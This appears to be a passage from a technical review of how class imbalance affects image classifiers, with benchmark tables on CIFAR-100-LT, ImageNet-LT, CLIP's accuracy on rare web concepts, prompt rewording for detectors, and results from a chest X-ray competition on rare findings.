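Balanced sampling throughout and final-layer retraining both lowered accuracy on the head classes by about four points, but balanced sampling raised tail accuracy by 8 points and retraining raised it by 19. The features learned from skewed data could evidently separate many tail images that the original final layer got wrong. Kang and colleagues conclude that imbalance might not be an issue for learning good features. That seems too strong, since the tail was still 34 points behind the head after retraining, and they had no network trained on balanced data for comparison.

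The final layer's weight vectors were also longer for common classes. A longer vector magnifies a class's logit, so the difference in length looked like a direct cause of the bias. Dividing each vector by a power of its length worked almost as well as retraining (49.4% overall).

However, Menon and colleagues found that this pattern depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. When they used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the vectors' lengths increased with class frequency. When they used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the lengths were either unrelated to frequency or greater for rare classes. The two optimisers gave similar balanced error, so long vectors can't be the general reason that models miss rare classes. Rescaling the vectors also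 doesn't help a model trained with Adam.

### Current accuracy on head and tail classes

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report more recent numbers in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They first train with balanced softmax, another name for the training version of logit adjustment, and then retrain the final layer on batches drawn equally from all classes. Each cell gives accuracy in percent for head, medium and tail classes. CIFAR-100-LT has an imbalance ratio of 100.

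| Training | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 / 36.2 / 9.9 | 68.8 / 47.0 / 22.4 | 39.2 / 18.5 / 6.6 |
| Ordinary, then final layer | 64.7 / 39.3 / 14.8 | 65.2 / 50.5 / 32.5 | 39.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 |
| Balanced softmax | 61.9 / 40.4 / 19.9 | 63.6 / 51.4 / 38.2 | 36.8 / 27.5 / 18.6 |
| Balanced softmax, then final layer | 57.2 / 41.0 / 25.1 | 54.5 / 48.5 / 45.1 | 26.2 / 30.5 / 28.4 |

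These groups don't quite match those of Kang and colleagues. Terven and colleagues give the usual cutoffs, but their overall accuracies equal the plain average of the three groups' accuracies, which implies that the groups are equal in size. Kang and colleagues' averages imply that only about one ImageNet-LT class in seven has fewer than 20 images. The "tail" in the newer ImageNet-LT figures therefore probably includes many classes that are less rare, which would help explain why ordinary training scores 22.4% on it rather than 7.7%.

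Terven and colleagues don't report tail-class accuracy after balanced training, which would be the ideal baseline for measuring how much of the rare-class loss retraining the final layer recovers. A rough substitute is the gap between head and tail accuracy after ordinary training, which is 56 points on CIFAR-100-LT, 46 on ImageNet-LT and 33 on Places-LT. Retraining the final layer of an ordinary network raises tail accuracy by 9%, 22% and 22% of that gap, and combining retraining with balanced softmax raises it by 27%, 49% and 67% of it.

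Even these figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because much of the last step's gain comes from giving up accuracy on the head classes. When retraining is added to balanced softmax, overall accuracy barely changes on CIFAR-100-LT (40.7% to 41.1%), rises a little on Places-LT (27.6% to 28.4%) and falls on ImageNet-LT (51.0% to 49.4%).

A likely reason is that the second stage corrects for class frequency twice. Its batches are already class-balanced, but its loss still includes the log prior. With unlimited data, this combination would favour rare classes more than minimising balanced error requires. On Places-LT, accuracy is higher on the tail classes than on the head classes. A developer might want that if misses on rare classes were especially harmful, but it does not mean the network has become better at telling classes apart.

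### What each remedy changes and what it costs

*Divide, Weight, and Route* (Wei, Ouyang and Ye, 2025) compares several methods that use more than one classifier, including the paper's own, DQRoute. The table below combines some of its results with others on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. It shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from each source's own figure for ordinary training.

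| Remedy | What it changes | Head | Tail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced sampling | How often each image appears in training | −9.0 | −1.6 | Yuan |
| Progressive sampling | The same, moving gradually from natural to equal shares | −1.8 | +2.7 | Yuan |
| Focal loss | Gives less weight to images the model finds easy | −13.8 | −2.5 | Terven and colleagues |
| LDAM-DRW | Larger margins for rare classes, with class weights late in training | −0.4 | +4.5 | Terven and colleagues |
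| Final-layer retraining | The last layer only | −1.2 | +4.9 | Terven and colleagues |
| Balanced softmax | Adds the log prior to the logits in the loss | −4.0 | +10.1 | Terven and colleagues |
| Balanced softmax and final-layer retraining | Both of the above | −8.7 | +15.2 | Terven and colleagues |
| RIDE | Combines several classifiers | +1.3 | +13.1 | Wei and colleagues |
| DQRoute | Combines three classifiers and gives difficult classes more weight | −4.2 | +28.0 | Wei and colleagues |

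Class-balanced sampling did not help the classes it was meant for. At this ratio, each class gets about 108 draws per pass through the data, so each of the rarest class's five images appears about 22 times per pass and more than 4,000 times over Yuan's 200 passes. Yuan attributes the result to the network memorising those few images. The 1.6-point drop on tail classes comes from only three runs per method, so it is safer to conclude that balanced sampling failed to help them than that it harmed them. The 9-point loss on head classes is much clearer.

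This seems to contradict Buda and colleagues, who found no sign that oversampling caused overfitting. But their rarest CIFAR-10 classes had 100 images, and repeating 100 images is less risky than repeating five. This can't fully explain the difference, because ImageNet-LT also has classes with five images, and class-balanced sampling doubled tail accuracy there. Progressive sampling may work better on CIFAR-100-LT because the network learns its features mostly from natural batches before the rare images start to dominate. It improved tail accuracy in all three of Yuan's runs, but its effect on overall accuracy was within the noise.

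Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a class weight and leaves the batches unchanged. *Beyond Static Costs* (Shinde, Shrey and colleagues, 2026) collects figures in which one common weighting scheme raises overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT only from 38.3% to 39.6%. A gain this small is roughly what theory predicts for a network that can fit its whole training set. The timing of the weights also matters. Adding them only in the last part of training raised accuracy with Cao and colleagues' margin loss from 39.6% to 42.0%.

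In Menon and colleagues' comparison, the logit-adjusted loss reduced balanced error on CIFAR-100-LT from 61.6% to 56.1%, compared with 58.2% for adjusting the logits after training and 60.4% for the margin loss without late weighting. On ImageNet-LT, the logit-adjusted loss reduced balanced error from 53.1% to 48.9%. It adds almost no computation, but the network still misclassifies more than half of the CIFAR-100-LT test images.

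RIDE improved accuracy on both head and tail classes, which shows that tail accuracy can improve without a loss on the head. It uses several classifiers, which makes the model larger and more complicated. DQRoute has the largest tail gain in the table, but its performance depends heavily on the training set-up. Wei and colleagues report 51.7% overall accuracy for it in one comparison and 42.5% in another, on the same benchmark at the same imbalance ratio.

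Developers can also try to make new examples of rare classes. An older method, SMOTE, interpolates between existing examples, while newer methods use image generators. Terven and colleagues report that one generative method, CBDM+DBG, has 30.1% accuracy on the tail of CIFAR-100-LT and 51.2% overall. They warn that the methods they list differ in network, training length and many other ways, so these figures don't show how much the generated images contributed.

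Terven and colleagues' own experiment is better controlled, although it used synthetic points in the network's feature space rather than synthetic images. They placed the points near the boundary between a class and its strongest competitor, to give rare classes more support where they needed it. Accuracy on the rare (tail) classes of CIFAR-100-LT fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. They think this happened because the strongest competitor of a rare class is usually a common one, so the synthetic points lay close to the common class and drew the rare class's weight vector towards it. Choosing the competitor at random avoided the drop, but they tried that in only one run.

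### Frequency or difficulty?

A rival explanation for low tail accuracy is that some classes are harder to recognise, however many images they have. There is good evidence that classes differ in this way. Ma, Dai and Chen (2025), in *Pursuing Better Decision Boundaries for Long-Tailed Object Detection via Category Information Amount*, examined a detector trained on Pascal VOC, a dataset with roughly equal numbers of objects per class. Its average precision still varied between classes and had little correlation with the number of objects. They also measured how varied each class's examples were, using the volume the examples occupy in the network's feature space. On the long-tailed dataset COCO-LT, this measure had a correlation of between −0.65 and −0.69 with average precision, so more varied classes tended to have lower precision.

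However, the weak correlation with counts on Pascal VOC tells us little about whether frequency matters, because the counts hardly differ between classes and so can't explain much variation. The finding does show that difficulty matters.

On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, Wei and colleagues report that ordinary training reaches 66.1% accuracy on head classes, 37.3% on medium classes and 10.6% on tail classes. They nevertheless describe the correlation between a class's accuracy and its number of images as weak, because some rare classes do well and some moderately common ones do badly. Given the 55-point gap between head and tail classes, it is hard to see how frequency could be a minor factor. More plausibly, frequency largely determines a group's average accuracy, while differences in difficulty make individual classes vary around that average.

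Shinde and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50 and measured the entropy of its predictions for each class, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Entropy at epoch 75 (the 75th pass through the training data) had a rank correlation of −0.94 with final test accuracy, the most striking evidence in favour of difficulty. Airplanes and cars had low entropy and high accuracy, while dogs and horses had high entropy and low accuracy. They conclude that entropy measures a class's intrinsic difficulty rather than its number of examples.

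The experiment can't support that conclusion. It covers only ten classes, and the entropy comes from the same skewed training run whose accuracy it predicts. A network that has seen few horses will probably be unsure about them, so entropy could be high because the class is rare. Shinde and colleagues also don't report which classes were rare. The usual version of CIFAR-10-LT makes classes rarer in the order the dataset numbers them, so airplanes and cars are the two most common. Their frequency would therefore predict their high accuracy just as well. A fairer test would measure entropy in a network trained on balanced data, then make different classes rare in turn.

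A training method that uses entropy to set class weights provides some indirect evidence that difficulty matters. Leaving out the entropy term lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 49.8% to 44.8%. But leaving out an unrelated term that stabilises training lowered it almost as much, to 45.8%, and the 49.8% is the best of several runs (the mean was 48.9%). Information about difficulty may well improve training, but frequency could still be the larger cause of tail errors.

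Choosing the rare classes at random most clearly separates the effect of rarity from that of class difficulty. On MNIST, Buda and colleagues repeated each setting 50 times with a new random choice of rare classes, so easy and hard digits were equally likely to lose images. In their most skewed ImageNet experiment, three random draws of the rare classes gave AUROCs of 0.907, 0.905 and 0.901. Difficulty can't explain drops that occur whichever classes are rare, but it can still explain why a model learns some classes and misses others with equally few images.

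### Rare images within a class

Some images that seem inherently difficult may instead be rare within their class. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* used CLIP, a vision-language model, to label images in 12 standard datasets with 20 attributes such as colour, material and shape. Ordinary networks were less accurate on images whose combination of attributes was rarer for their class. A single rare attribute did not consistently lower accuracy, perhaps because an object with a rare colour can still have a common shape. The finding is a correlation, and images with rare combinations may be harder for other reasons, such as clutter or an odd camera angle.

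Feldman and Zhang tested causation more directly. They trained many networks on random subsets of standard datasets, then compared the networks trained on a particular image with those that were not. Because the subsets were random, a difference in accuracy on a test image is due to the training image. They used this comparison to identify their pairs of similar, unusual images.

Their result suggests that a single image can matter even in a class with hundreds of others. But remedies based on class labels would give a white wheelchair photographed from behind no more weight than any other wheelchair.

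Rare classes also appear to be more fragile. *TAET* (2025), a paper on training with long-tailed data, reports that they lose more accuracy than common classes under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to fool the model. Models in hospitals and cars rarely face such attacks, so this finding is little direct evidence about the cases they miss in everyday use. It is consistent with the theory that a model's decision boundary lies too close to its few rare examples.

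### How the benchmarks differ from real use

The experiments show that skew lowers accuracy on rare classes, but the size of the drop may not carry over to products. CIFAR images are tiny, and the network Yuan used on them has only about 0.47 million parameters and starts from random weights. Starting from a model already trained on web images changes the results a great deal. Shinde and colleagues list LIFT, a method that does this, at 77.0% on ImageNet-LT, compared with 50.1% for their own method. Some of the reported scores are also a little too high, because Yuan reports the best test accuracy from any epoch and, on CIFAR-10, Buda and colleagues kept the best test score out of eight runs.

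The artificial tails are also simpler than real ones. Random deletion leaves an unbiased sample of each class, whereas the few training images of a rare disease may all come from a single hospital. Every test image in the benchmarks belongs to one of the listed classes, but a car's camera mostly records things that belong to none of them.

The choice of test set can reverse the ranking of two models, and no hospital or road has equal numbers of every class. On a balanced test, Terven and colleagues' ordinary network gets 37% of images right, and their network with balanced softmax and retraining gets 41%. Suppose instead that images in use came in the same proportions as the training images of CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, with about 79% from the most common third of classes, 17% from the middle third and 4% from the rarest. If accuracy is uniform within each group, the ordinary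 network would get about 59% right and the other network about 53%.

Out of 1,000 such images, the retrained network makes about 69 more errors on the common classes, 8 fewer on the middle ones and 6 fewer on the rare ones. Retraining is therefore worthwhile only if an error on a rare class is at least about 11 times as harmful as an error on any other. A missed pneumothorax might well be that harmful, but CIFAR-100's classes include apples, beds and bicycles, so a developer can't use the benchmark to determine which of the two networks is safer.

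## Studies of models pretrained on web images

Most of the networks in the benchmark experiments started from random weights, so they had to learn a class with five training images from those five images alone. Many current vision models are first pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, where a category that is rare in a hospital's or carmaker's own data may be plentiful. Pretraining considerably narrows the gap between common and rare categories. But many concepts are rare on the web too, and pretrained models are still less accurate on them, on average.

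Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI published in 2021, and open copies of it. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a wheelchair", and the model outputs the class whose phrase vector is closest in angle to the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples for the task.

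### Estimating how common a concept is

Captioned images have no class labels to count, so researchers have to estimate how often a concept appears. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for the common names of each concept and searched for those names in the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B, two public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion images. They then used Llama 2, another language model, to discard captions that used a name in another sense, such as a caption about a tiger shark when the concept was the tiger. They adjusted the definitions they gave Llama 2 until more than 85% of the captions it kept were relevant in a small sample checked by hand.

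Searching only the captions misses anything they don't mention, and it also counts images that don't show what the caption describes. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) addressed the second problem in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, searched the captions for each one, ran an image-tagging model over the images, and counted an image only if both searches found the concept. Captions often describe something other than the image. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

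Both counts are noisy. Parashar and colleagues say they can't measure how many relevant images their search missed, because nobody has labelled the full collections. The tagging model may also miss rare concepts more often than common ones, which would make the rare ones look rarer than they are. A twofold error hardly matters for a concept with a million images but could matter for one with a handful.

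Still, there is strong evidence for a long tail of rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two thirds of the concepts they studied were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. Concept frequencies in four public datasets correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.97, even though different groups had collected and filtered the datasets differently. The leading AI companies don't disclose their training data, but if they draw heavily on the web, their data probably have a similar tail.

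Deliberate balancing only partly removes class imbalance. The training set for MetaCLIP, a later model of the same type as CLIP, was built from 500,000 search phrases, with at most 20,000 images for each. According to Parashar and colleagues, the average phrase still had about 1,200 images, and more than half had fewer than 50, because the web didn't contain more.

### Accuracy on common and rare concepts

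Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. In every comparison, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of pretraining images}).$$

Each tenfold increase in images therefore raises accuracy by the same amount, $b$. If $b$ were 10 percentage points, for example, a concept with 100 images and 30% accuracy would need 100,000 images to reach 60%.

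When a concept has more pretraining images, some of them are also more likely to closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a pretraining set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

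The "Let It Wag!" test set covers the 290 concepts that were rarest across the pretraining sets, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. It has about 130,000 images, spread evenly over the concepts. The 40 CLIP models tested were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Among larger models, this gap narrowed as accuracy rose, with each extra percentage point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

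Parashar and colleagues defined the tail as the least frequent fifth of classes in each test dataset. The table gives percent accuracy for one CLIP architecture, first with standard prompts and then with two remedies. One replaces each class name with the synonym that appears most often in the captions. The other trains a new final layer on up to 500 retrieved pretraining images per class.

| Pretraining set and method | ImageNet, head / tail | Mean of nine datasets, head / tail |
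|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, standard prompts | 64.8 / 55.2 | 65.7 / 52.5 |
| LAION-400M, common synonyms | 65.4 / 56.2 | 67.8 / 56.9 |
| LAION-400M, new final layer | 67.8 / 58.9 | 72.5 / 56.0 |
| LAION-2B, standard prompts | 68.0 / 61.0 | 68.6 / 58.4 |
| LAION-2B, common synonyms | 68.2 / 61.6 | 69.8 / 61.8 |
| LAION-2B, new final layer | 69.8 / 64.8 | 76.2 / 63.6 |

With standard prompts, the gap between head and tail classes on ImageNet is 9.6 points for the smaller pretraining set and 7.0 for the larger. Ordinary training on ImageNet-LT left a gap of 46 points. The comparison is loose because the two tails are defined differently, but the gaps differ so much that pretraining very probably helps.

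More data also seems to help the tail more than a strict logarithmic law would predict. Under that law, multiplying every concept's count by five would raise every concept's accuracy by the same amount and leave the gap between head and tail unchanged. In the table, going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, a dataset five times as large, raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.8 points on the tail and 3.2 on the head. This agrees with the faster progress of larger models on "Let It Wag!".

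CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake, which Parashar and colleagues identified as one of the rarest.

These results don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to rarity. A night snake is rare on the web, but it also looks like many other snakes, while a T-shirt is common and easy to recognise. Removing near-copies of the test images doesn't control for this difference in difficulty. Retraining the final layer on roughly balanced data didn't close the gap either, and averaged across the nine datasets, the gap grew. That could be because the rare classes are harder, because the model learned worse features for them in pretraining, or because the captions yielded fewer good images of them.

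Two papers from 2025 extended the finding to combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* adapted Udandarao and colleagues' counting method to images whose objects had never appeared together in pretraining. The frequency of the individual objects in pretraining predicted CLIP's performance on the new combinations.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used synthetic images of paired concepts. It measured familiarity by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two concepts occur together than they would by chance. Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.99 and varied by 18 percentage points, and larger models brought only limited improvement. A correlation that high presumably comes from averaging over groups of images, so it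 doesn't mean that co-occurrence determines the result on any one image. But it is a reason to worry that models may fail on familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, such as a wheelchair on a motorway, and counting the wheelchairs in the training data would not reveal that risk.

### Why CLIP tolerates skew better than ordinary classifiers

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took a more favourable view of pretraining in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* For 41 open CLIP models, they computed the rank correlation between each ImageNet class's frequency in the pretraining data and the model's accuracy on that class. The correlation was weaker than for ordinary supervised classifiers, and it shrank as the pretraining sets grew. CLIP also showed little tendency to output common classes more often than rare ones.

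This can be reconciled with the logarithmic trend. Udandarao and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of many concepts with similar frequencies, which removes most of the variation between individual concepts, while Wen and colleagues kept that variation. If some rare classes have 90% accuracy and others 10%, frequency can predict the average well but the accuracy of a particular class poorly. Wen and colleagues also found that tail classes did worse on average, with a wide spread.

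To find out where CLIP's robustness to class imbalance comes from, Wen and colleagues trained CLIP and ordinary classifiers from scratch on the same set of about 450,000 captioned images. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step, so training on an image of a common class also lowers the scores of all the rare classes. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch, which covered about 600 of the 1,000 classes in a batch of 1,024 images. The researchers imitated this in an ordinary classifier by leaving out randomly chosen classes at each step. This reduced its bias towards common classes to about the level of a CLIP model trained with simple template captions. Keeping around 100 classes worked best.

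More descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts also helped, but the skew of web data did not. When Wen and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the more skewed one produced more biased models.

In one experiment, they cut the rare classes to one training image each, or none, and CLIP trained from scratch failed on them. They then repeated the training with the text network from the original CLIP, which had already learned from a far larger set of captioned images, and accuracy on the same classes rose greatly. The classes were no easier the second time, so missing data must have caused at least part of the first failure. In an ordinary classifier trained without images of these classes, their class vectors collapsed together, much like the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues described.

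CLIP can sometimes recognise a class that its training captions rarely or never mention. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes that appeared fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. It got 72% on the potter's wheel, which had one matching caption, and 48% on the Kuvasz, a dog breed with none, but 0% on another class with one caption. The search may have missed some images of these classes, so the true counts could be higher.

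The models were also less robust to class imbalance outside everyday photographs. Even for models pretrained on 400 million images or more, accuracy followed class frequency more closely on bird species, flower species and satellite images. Wen and colleagues suggest that such images are rare on the web and too unlike other images for the model to generalise from them. The same may well be true of X-rays, so CLIP's results on ImageNet are poor evidence that it would recognise rare diseases.

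### Adapting a pretrained model to skewed data

Developers usually fine-tune a web-trained model, which means they continue training it on their own smaller dataset, and this dataset is often skewed. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found that this can reduce accuracy on rare classes. They compared training only a new final layer on top of CLIP with fine-tuning the whole network. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 73.5% with the final layer alone and 72.9% with full fine-tuning, and on Places-LT it was 48.5% and 46.4%. Full fine-tuning improved accuracy on common classes but reduced it by more on rare ones.

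This happened even though Shi and colleagues used the logit-adjusted loss, which is meant to correct for class frequency. When every weight can change, the network learns features that fit the few training images of a tail class closely, and the features of new images from that class no longer fall near those of the training images. The new images look less typical of their class than they are, so the model gives them too low a probability. Adjusting the class prior can't fix this, because the error is in $P(x \mid y)$, as it was for the patients without chest drains.

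Limiting how many weights can change reduces the damage. Shi and colleagues trained only 0.1% to 2% of the weights, chosen arbitrarily, and froze the rest. The model did as well on head classes as it did under full fine-tuning, and better on tail classes. Their full method, LIFT, uses small added modules instead of arbitrary weights and initializes the final layer with CLIP's text vectors for the class names. A class with five images then starts from what the text network learned in pretraining instead of from random numbers.

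ImageNet-LT understates the difficulty of recognizing truly rare classes. Its creators made the "tail" classes rare by removing images from the training set, so CLIP had probably seen many web images of most of these classes before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether fine-tuning preserves what CLIP has already learned. CLIP would have learned less about a disease that is rare both in a hospital's data and on the web. Shi and colleagues' results on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally skewed dataset of 8,142 species, suggest how CLIP might perform in such cases. Without fine-tuning, it classified broad groups such as kingdoms and phyla accurately but was poor at identifying species.

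### Changing only the prompt

A model can also miss a class that it is able to recognise, because the user's wording doesn't activate the right features. For example, Parashar and colleagues found that captions in LAION use "ATM" about ten times as often as "cash machine", and that asking for the more common name improved recognition of the same photographs. For the model pretrained on LAION-400M, using common synonyms raised accuracy across the nine datasets by 4.4 points on tail classes and 2.1 points on head classes.

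Fernandez, Jahangiri and Sekeh (2026), in *C-GAP*, applied the idea to open-vocabulary detectors, which locate whatever objects a text prompt describes. A small vision-language model wrote a prompt for each image, describing the scene and estimating the count of each kind of object. It then rewrote the prompts up to 15 times, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average precision on the least common class. Average precision on that class rose in 10 of 12 combinations of four detectors and three datasets, with no change to the detectors' weights. YOLO-World's average precision rose from 17.7% to 32.1% for buses in COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Grounding DINO's rose from 0% to 10.3% for bicycles at a road junction in Chula Vista, California, where about 80% of labelled objects were cars.

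These gains are probably inflated. Fernandez and colleagues describe the method as free of annotation, but computing average precision requires labels. They also chose the best prompts on the same images they used to report the results, and included the starting prompts among the candidates, so the score could not fall. The starting point was sometimes weak as well. In a separate comparison of fixed prompts on COCO, YOLO-World scored 24.5% on buses with the object counts alone and 13.4% with the combined prompt. OmDet-Turbo, a third detector, gained 9.5 points on buses, but its mean over all classes fell by 2.1 points.

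The classes were also not rare in the sense used in the pretraining studies. Buses were the least common of five classes in the test images, but pictures of buses are common on the web. The experiment therefore shows only that the detectors must already have contained information about buses and bicycles that the first prompts failed to draw out, since the weights stayed fixed. A miss does not prove that a model never learned the class, and rewording the prompt may be an easy fix to try before collecting more data.

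A safety tester who tries only one prompt may underestimate what a model can do. Reporting the best of 16 prompts may overestimate what a product will do, because a camera at a junction, for example, has no labels to show which wording is best for each frame.

### Newer multimodal models

In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested two 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the openly available Qwen2.5-VL, on 495 video clips divided equally among 11 emotions. They measured performance on each emotion by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only if both are high.

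| Emotion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Disappointment | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Helplessness | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Google doesn't publish Gemini's training data, so Agarwal and colleagues used the frequency of each emotion's name in Google Books as a substitute. This frequency had a correlation with F1 of 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen. With only 11 emotions, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.94. Word counts in books are an indirect measure of how many labelled faces were in a model's training data, and Agarwal and colleagues call the measure non-causal. The models might score well on happiness simply because a smile is easy to see.

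Agarwal and colleagues have two better arguments for a frequency effect. First, the models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never sadness as disappointment. A learned preference for common labels would produce errors in one direction like this, whereas mere resemblance between the two emotions should produce errors in both. This isn't decisive, since disappointment could be the less distinctive expression. Second, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on a balanced set of about 1,500 clips improved its results on the rare emotions and made its predictions more even, so the model could learn these categories at least to some extent. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Gemini, whose weights are not public.

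How well a model recognizes emotions is weak evidence of how well it recognizes rare diagnoses, because people often disagree about what a face expresses, while a biopsy or a later scan can often settle what an X-ray showed. Google has also released newer models since, and a 2025 model's low score may not apply to them.

More recent models do very well on simple visual questions, though not perfectly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to succeed consistently within a group, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google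 DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Occasional independent errors would explain most of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time ($0.97^4 \approx 0.885$). The single-try error rate is therefore the important number for a system that encounters the same kind of object thousands of times, and 2% to 4% would be far too high for a car. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their error rates don't estimate how often a model goes wrong on ordinary images.

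Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The exam includes common objects such as mugs and neon signs and does not measure rarity, so it is mainly useful here as a baseline. If the best models still misread some pictures of familiar things, an error on a rare disease or an unusual vehicle is not necessarily due to its rarity. A test needs common cases of similar difficulty to show whether rarity contributed to the error.

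## Tests on naturally rare diseases and road objects

Tests on hospital scans and street recordings can show that current models still miss rare cases. They are weaker evidence about the cause than controlled experiments, where researchers can pick at random which classes will be rare. A rare disease may also be faint on an X-ray, and a rare road object may also be small, so a model may miss them for reasons other than rarity.

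### Thirty findings on chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues ran the CXR-LT 2026 competition between November 2025 and February 2026. Teams trained models on 142,928 chest X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from Spanish radiology reports. The models then predicted which of 30 findings, including diseases, medical devices and "normal", appeared in each of 1,400 test X-rays. Radiologists had reviewed the test labels. Twenty-one teams submitted final predictions. Dong and colleagues describe six entries for this task, five of which used a loss or sampling method meant to correct for class imbalance.

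The winning model had an mAP of 0.585 and a mean AUROC of 0.926, but its mean sensitivity was only 0.296. On average, the model flagged a given finding in fewer than a third of the X-rays that showed it.

These three numbers are compatible because only sensitivity depends on the threshold. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold as a probability of 0.5 for every finding. Suppose 14 of the 1,400 X-rays show some finding, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.3 and every other X-ray less than 0.2. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC and average precision are both 1, but no X-ray reaches 0.5, so the sensitivity is zero. The class prior produces low probabilities like these for a rare finding.

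The sensitivity of 0.296 therefore partly reflects a poor choice of threshold. The third-placed model ranked the images less well (mAP 0.460) but had a sensitivity of 0.505 at the same threshold. A hospital could detect more cases by setting a lower threshold for each finding, but with an mAP of 0.585, this would produce a lot of false alarms for many findings.

### Does performance fall with frequency?

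Dong and colleagues also report mAP by how common the findings are:

| Final rank | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1% to 10%) | Rare (0.1% to 1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| 2nd | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| 3rd | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| 4th | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5th | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
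| 6th | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

They conclude that performance consistently decreases as diseases become rarer. All six models do score much lower on rare findings than on common ones, but the table supports a weaker conclusion, partly because average precision depends on prevalence. A model that ranks images at random has an average precision about equal to the share of positive images, so its score would also fall as findings become rarer. Rarity lowers a useful model's score too, because there are more false alarms for each true case.

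The drop in performance from medium to rare findings is also surprisingly small. The winner scored 0.016 lower on the rare findings, which were a tenth as frequent, and the third-placed model scored slightly higher on them than on the medium ones.

The winner's 0.826 on very rare findings looks like a breakthrough, but it probably rests on very few X-rays. The scores in the last column are the means of these six findings:

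| Finding | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema (damaged air sacs) | 1.000 | 0.121 | 0.255 | 0.503 | 0.126 | 0.036 |
| Azygos lobe (a harmless variant) | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.892 | 0.012 | 0.693 | 0.017 |
| Hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung) | 1.000 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) | 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.129 | 0.148 |
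| Pneumothorax | 0.608 | 0.143 | 0.437 | 0.689 | 0.076 | 0.013 |
| Pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) | 0.571 | 0.146 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.518 | 0.006 |

The test set probably contained only one X-ray showing hydropneumothorax. When a finding appears in a single test image, average precision is one divided by that image's rank, and the hydropneumothorax scores of 1.000, 0.167 and 0.013 would match ranks of 1, 6 and about 77. The scores for subcutaneous emphysema and pneumoperitoneum are consistent with as few as two positive X-rays each.

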